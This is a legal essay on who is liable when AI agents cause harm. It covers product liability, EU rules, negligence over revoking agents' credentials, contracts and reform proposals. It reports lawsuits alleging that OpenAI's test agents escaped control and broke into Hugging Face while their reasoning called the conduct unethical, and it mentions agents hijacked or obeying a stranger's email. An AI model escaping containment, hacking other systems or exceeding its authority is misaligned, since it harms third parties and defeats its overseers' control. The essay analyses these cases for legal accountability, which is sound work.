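A claimant who relies on product liability doesn't have to prove ordinary negligence by the manufacturer, but in the United States she may first have to show that software is a product. The rules developed around physical goods and do not normally cover services or ideas. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleges that a chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came before any trial, so it did not decide whether the app was defective.

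Under that distinction, the lack of a confirmation step before large orders looks like a design fault. It is harder to say whether the agent's choice of the 6206 bearing over the 6205 is also a matter of design.

More rulings should follow. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve product liability cases about psychological harm from ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Florida's suit against OpenAI has ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. These cases all concern what a chatbot told people. A court might find it easier to treat an agent as a product, because placing an order or deleting a file is less like speech than a chatbot's reply is.

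#### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. It can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

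A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after sale, but this exception does not cover defects in software that it still controls, for example through updates. A vendor that runs a customer's agent on its own servers keeps that control. It can still defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless the member state has removed that defence.

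Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not property used only for business or data used for professional purposes. A firm left with bearings it can't use would therefore get no compensation. The directive may also be little help to someone harmed by a model that escapes from a developer's internal test, because that model has not been put on the market.

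In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let a court presume that a deployer's breach of a duty of care caused an AI's output, if the claimant proved the breach and proved that it had probably influenced the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims still depend on each country's law. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Recent incidents with agents, including some during testing, have renewed calls for EU legislation.

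### Liability for another's acts

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This rule does not fit an AI purchasing agent, even if it has replaced a night buyer, because the employer's liability depends on the employee having done something wrong, and software has no legal duty of care to breach.

It is also hard to decide whether an agent acted within the scope of its job. An employer usually isn't liable when a delivery driver takes the van to visit a friend and hits a cyclist, because the trip was personal. An agent has no personal business. If it breaks into a database to finish a task, it is still doing its employer's work, but by means the employer would have forbidden. And if a firm rents its agent, the vendor may look like an independent contractor, and a customer isn't normally liable for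 a contractor's wrongs.

There is still a fair argument for extending the rule, because a firm should not be able to reduce what it owes victims by replacing a careless human buyer with software that makes the same mistakes. But courts would then need a standard for deciding when the software's behavior makes the firm liable. Comparing it to a reasonable human buyer would work poorly, since a program can read a thousand catalogue pages in a minute and can wrongly treat a stranger's email as an instruction.

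In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, whose AI screens job applicants, had acted as the legal agent of the employers that used it. The legal agent in that claim was the company, not its software. If the reasoning survives trial, claimants could hold a vendor directly liable when an employer has handed it part of the employer's decision-making. The ruling was preliminary, and courts have not yet settled on a rule for harm caused by AI agents that act unattended.

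### Sector rules and the EU AI Act

In some industries, a firm can breach its legal duties before anyone is harmed. Blycha and colleagues cite *ASIC v RI Advice Group*, a 2022 Australian case in which a financial firm broke the law by managing a known cyber risk inadequately. A bank might similarly break the law if its agents hold credentials that nobody can revoke. Such breaches usually lead to penalties, and whether a victim can also claim compensation depends on the statute.

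The EU AI Act requires human oversight of uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. An agent that reorders bearings is probably not high-risk. For high-risk uses, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee and interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, suspend it if a serious risk appears, and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

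These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A claimant who relies on these duties must therefore establish which date applies to the system that harmed her. The Act does not itself give her a right to compensation, but a breach can be evidence of fault. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product that breaks a mandatory safety requirement is presumed defective if the requirement was meant to prevent the harm she suffered.

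### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI:

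- tested models it knew to be dangerous, with protections deliberately left out, in a flawed environment;
- assured the public that such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before, that agents had got out;
- learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it, days later; and
- admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

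California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

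On the unfair competition claim, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's safety statements were likely to mislead people and whether its testing was unlawful or unfair. The state doesn't need to prove that any particular customer lost money.

The public nuisance claim is less certain. The state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, and courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. A California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company harms only that company. California answers that OpenAI and others have since discovered similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, and that anything connected to the internet is at risk. If the state wins, the judge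 will have to write an order precise enough for OpenAI to know which tests it may run.

#### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, had sued OpenAI seven weeks earlier, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law and relies on AB 316 to preempt the defense that the agents acted alone. LASST seeks injunctions but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

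LASST must first show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit. Hugging Face would have no difficulty showing its own injury, but LASST says it went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting.

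The accusation also requires that OpenAI knowingly accessed the other company's computers or knowingly caused the access. AB 316 removes a defense, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI knew. LASST cites METR's finding that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as out of scope and unethical. If employees had written that, a court might well treat their knowledge as the company's. There is no settled rule on whether a company is considered to know what is in its software's written reasoning.

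### When failing to revoke is a fault

California's allegation about missed signs suggests that failing to stop an agent could itself be negligent. Blycha and colleagues argue that it can be, and that the fault may begin before the agent runs. They say that agents have exceeded their instructions in enough published incidents that a responsible director could not approve a deployment without measures to limit and revoke the agent's authority.

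An American case about a barge suggests how a court might test this. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss it would cause. The court held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, and confined its ruling to those hours.

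The same test applies to the lifetime of a token. Suppose an agent can move money out of customers' accounts, and a hijacker would take $1,000 a minute until the token expired. On average, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left when the deployer revokes it, and a five-minute token has two and a half. The shorter token therefore saves $27,500 per hijacking. If the chance of a hijacking is 2% a year, that saving is worth $550 a year. A deployer would look careless for refusing to spend $200 on the extra server capacity, but not for refusing to spend $5,000. In court, the two sides would mostly argue about how likely a hijacking was.

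A deployer can't defend itself merely by showing that everyone else uses one-hour tokens. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. A similar argument could answer OpenAI's point that every major lab has the same problem.

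For a purchasing agent that runs unattended, reasonable care might require:

- a limit on the night's total spending;
- an alarm that reaches somebody with permission to stop the agent;
- a token lifetime that suits the agent's speed and the harm it could do;
- a rehearsal that shows the revocation reaches every gateway; and
- a way to withdraw unfinished orders.

A company can take reasonable care without stopping the agent at every alarm, because most alarms may be false and a wrongful stop can also harm people who depend on the agent. Restarting carries risks too. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed its tests two days later, shortly before the break-in. If that is right, a court could ask what OpenAI had learned before it resumed the tests.

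#### The exposure window as evidence

The length of an exposure window can help prove both that a deployer was careless and how much harm that caused. In the earlier example of a hijacked agent that placed one bad order a minute, five of its 35 orders went through after the on-call owner had revoked the credential. A 40-second window would have allowed at most one. If the shorter window was practical, a victim could blame the longer one for at least four orders. For the 30 orders placed before the revocation, she would have to prove some other fault, such as missing spending limits or too few staff.

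The outcome will usually depend on the firm's own records, which should show when the alarm went off, when somebody decided to revoke the credential and when a service last accepted it. A firm that didn't record the last of these times will struggle to contradict a claimant's estimate of it. If the firm shortens the lifetime of its tokens after the incident, American courts generally won't let the claimant use that change as proof of negligence, because allowing this would discourage firms from fixing their systems.

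Other parties that could have stopped the agent usually have no duty to do so, because the common law does not generally require a bystander to prevent harm that somebody else is causing. A supplier that notices odd orders usually falls under this rule, but a vendor that has promised to watch for them can have a duty to do it carefully.

### What a contract can shift

A contract between vendor and deployer can specify who monitors the agent, who must revoke its access, how quickly, and who bears the loss if revocation is late. Suppose a vendor promises to cut off an agent within five minutes of a request, but caps its total liability at one year's fees, $12,000. If the vendor takes an hour and the delay costs the deployer $50,000, the deployer can recover at most $12,000, unless it negotiated a higher cap for this failure or the law overrides the cap.

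A liability cap in a contract between two companies doesn't bind an outsider whom the agent harmed. That person can sue to recover the whole loss from whichever company was at fault, and the contract then determines whether one company must reimburse the other. The EU's Product Liability Directive also bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive.

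Contracts matter most for purely financial losses, which other legal routes seldom cover. A deployer should read the vendor's revocation promise together with the cap on its liability. If a vendor promises to revoke credentials within five minutes but owes only a one-month refund when it fails, it has little reason to keep staff on overnight to handle revocations.

### The overnight order, party by party

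Suppose the order the purchasing agent queued at 01:55 was worth $4,000, and the supplier will take the parts back for a $600 fee. The firm can return the parts, pay the fee, and then look for somebody to reimburse it.

| Party | Possible claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | The supplier claims the price or the fee | The firm pays if the contract stands, which depends on actual or apparent authority |
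| The purchasing manager | The firm claims that she wrote a poor mandate | It might discipline her but would rarely sue her |
| The vendor | The firm claims that the agent did not work as promised | The firm recovers up to the cap, if it can prove a breach |
| The model's developer | The firm claims negligence | The claim probably fails, because the loss is purely financial and the two have no contract |
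| The supplier | The firm claims that it should have held the order after the alarm | The claim fails unless a contract required this or a withdrawal arrived before 02:10 |

Slow revocation didn't contribute to this loss, because the agent had sent the order before the alarm. The firm isn't liable to anyone else for failing to withdraw the order before 02:10, since only the firm lost money. But if the firm sues the vendor, the vendor can argue that a simple message to the supplier would have avoided the loss.

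AB 316 adds little here, because a supplier suing for the price relies on the contract. It would matter if the same agent had unlocked a loading bay at night and a visitor had fallen in. The visitor could sue the firm and the vendor for negligence, and AB 316 would bar both from arguing in defense that the agent acted on its own. In Europe, the visitor might also have a product liability claim against the vendor.

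### Proposals for reform

#### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm its activity causes, however careful it was. Many legal systems apply it to blasting with explosives. If it applied to AI agents, victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model, and the companies that profit from the agents would pay for the harm.

Two proposals in the US Congress, neither of which is law, would put more liability on developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

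In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) makes a related proposal for criminal law. An agent can hire people online for physical jobs, and they may not know that they are helping with a crime. The user may have asked for something legal, the developer may not have foreseen the result, and the agent cannot have criminal intent. Krook would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. Knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be an offence based on intent.

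One objection to strict liability is that it can fall on the wrong party. If a deployer gives an agent unrestricted access to its customers' files against the developer's advice, the deployer could have prevented the resulting harm most easily, but a rule aimed only at developers would make the developer liable. Blycha and colleagues also argue that unless companies have systems for managing the risk and insuring against it, its scale would discourage the use of agents altogether.

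#### Compulsory insurance

Drivers in most countries must carry insurance, so victims get paid even if the driver has no money. A similar rule for agents would protect victims when a small operator goes bankrupt. Insurers could also charge less to insure agents with short exposure windows and tested alarms, which would reward good practice before any accident.

Agents are hard to insure because they may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $50,000 loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $5 million a year and will seldom pay much more than $6 million. If all the agents run on one model and a single flaw can make them all fail, it may pay nothing for decades and then $500 million in one year. The average is the same, but many insurers couldn't survive that year. Insurers also have little history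 from which to estimate the 1%, and a premium based on a guess could price out small firms with safe agents.

#### A registered responsible person

If a register named a responsible person for each agent, a victim would know whom to sue. Scott Shambaugh would not have had to appeal to an anonymous operator to come forward. A register could also make duties to revoke an agent's credentials easier to enforce, because the person named could not claim that someone else was responsible for the agent.

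Registering a party as liable for an agent does little good if that party can't pay damages or stop the agent. An operator could register a shell company with no assets, and a large firm could nominate a junior employee who has no authority to shut the agent down. A legislature could therefore require the registered party to hold insurance and to be able to revoke the agent's access at any hour. That would be reasonable for an agent that moves money for thousands of customers, but a hobbyist whose agent sorts photographs would face the same requirements unless the law exempted low-risk uses. The legislature would then have to decide which uses count as low-risk, given that an owner can quickly grant an agent new permissions.
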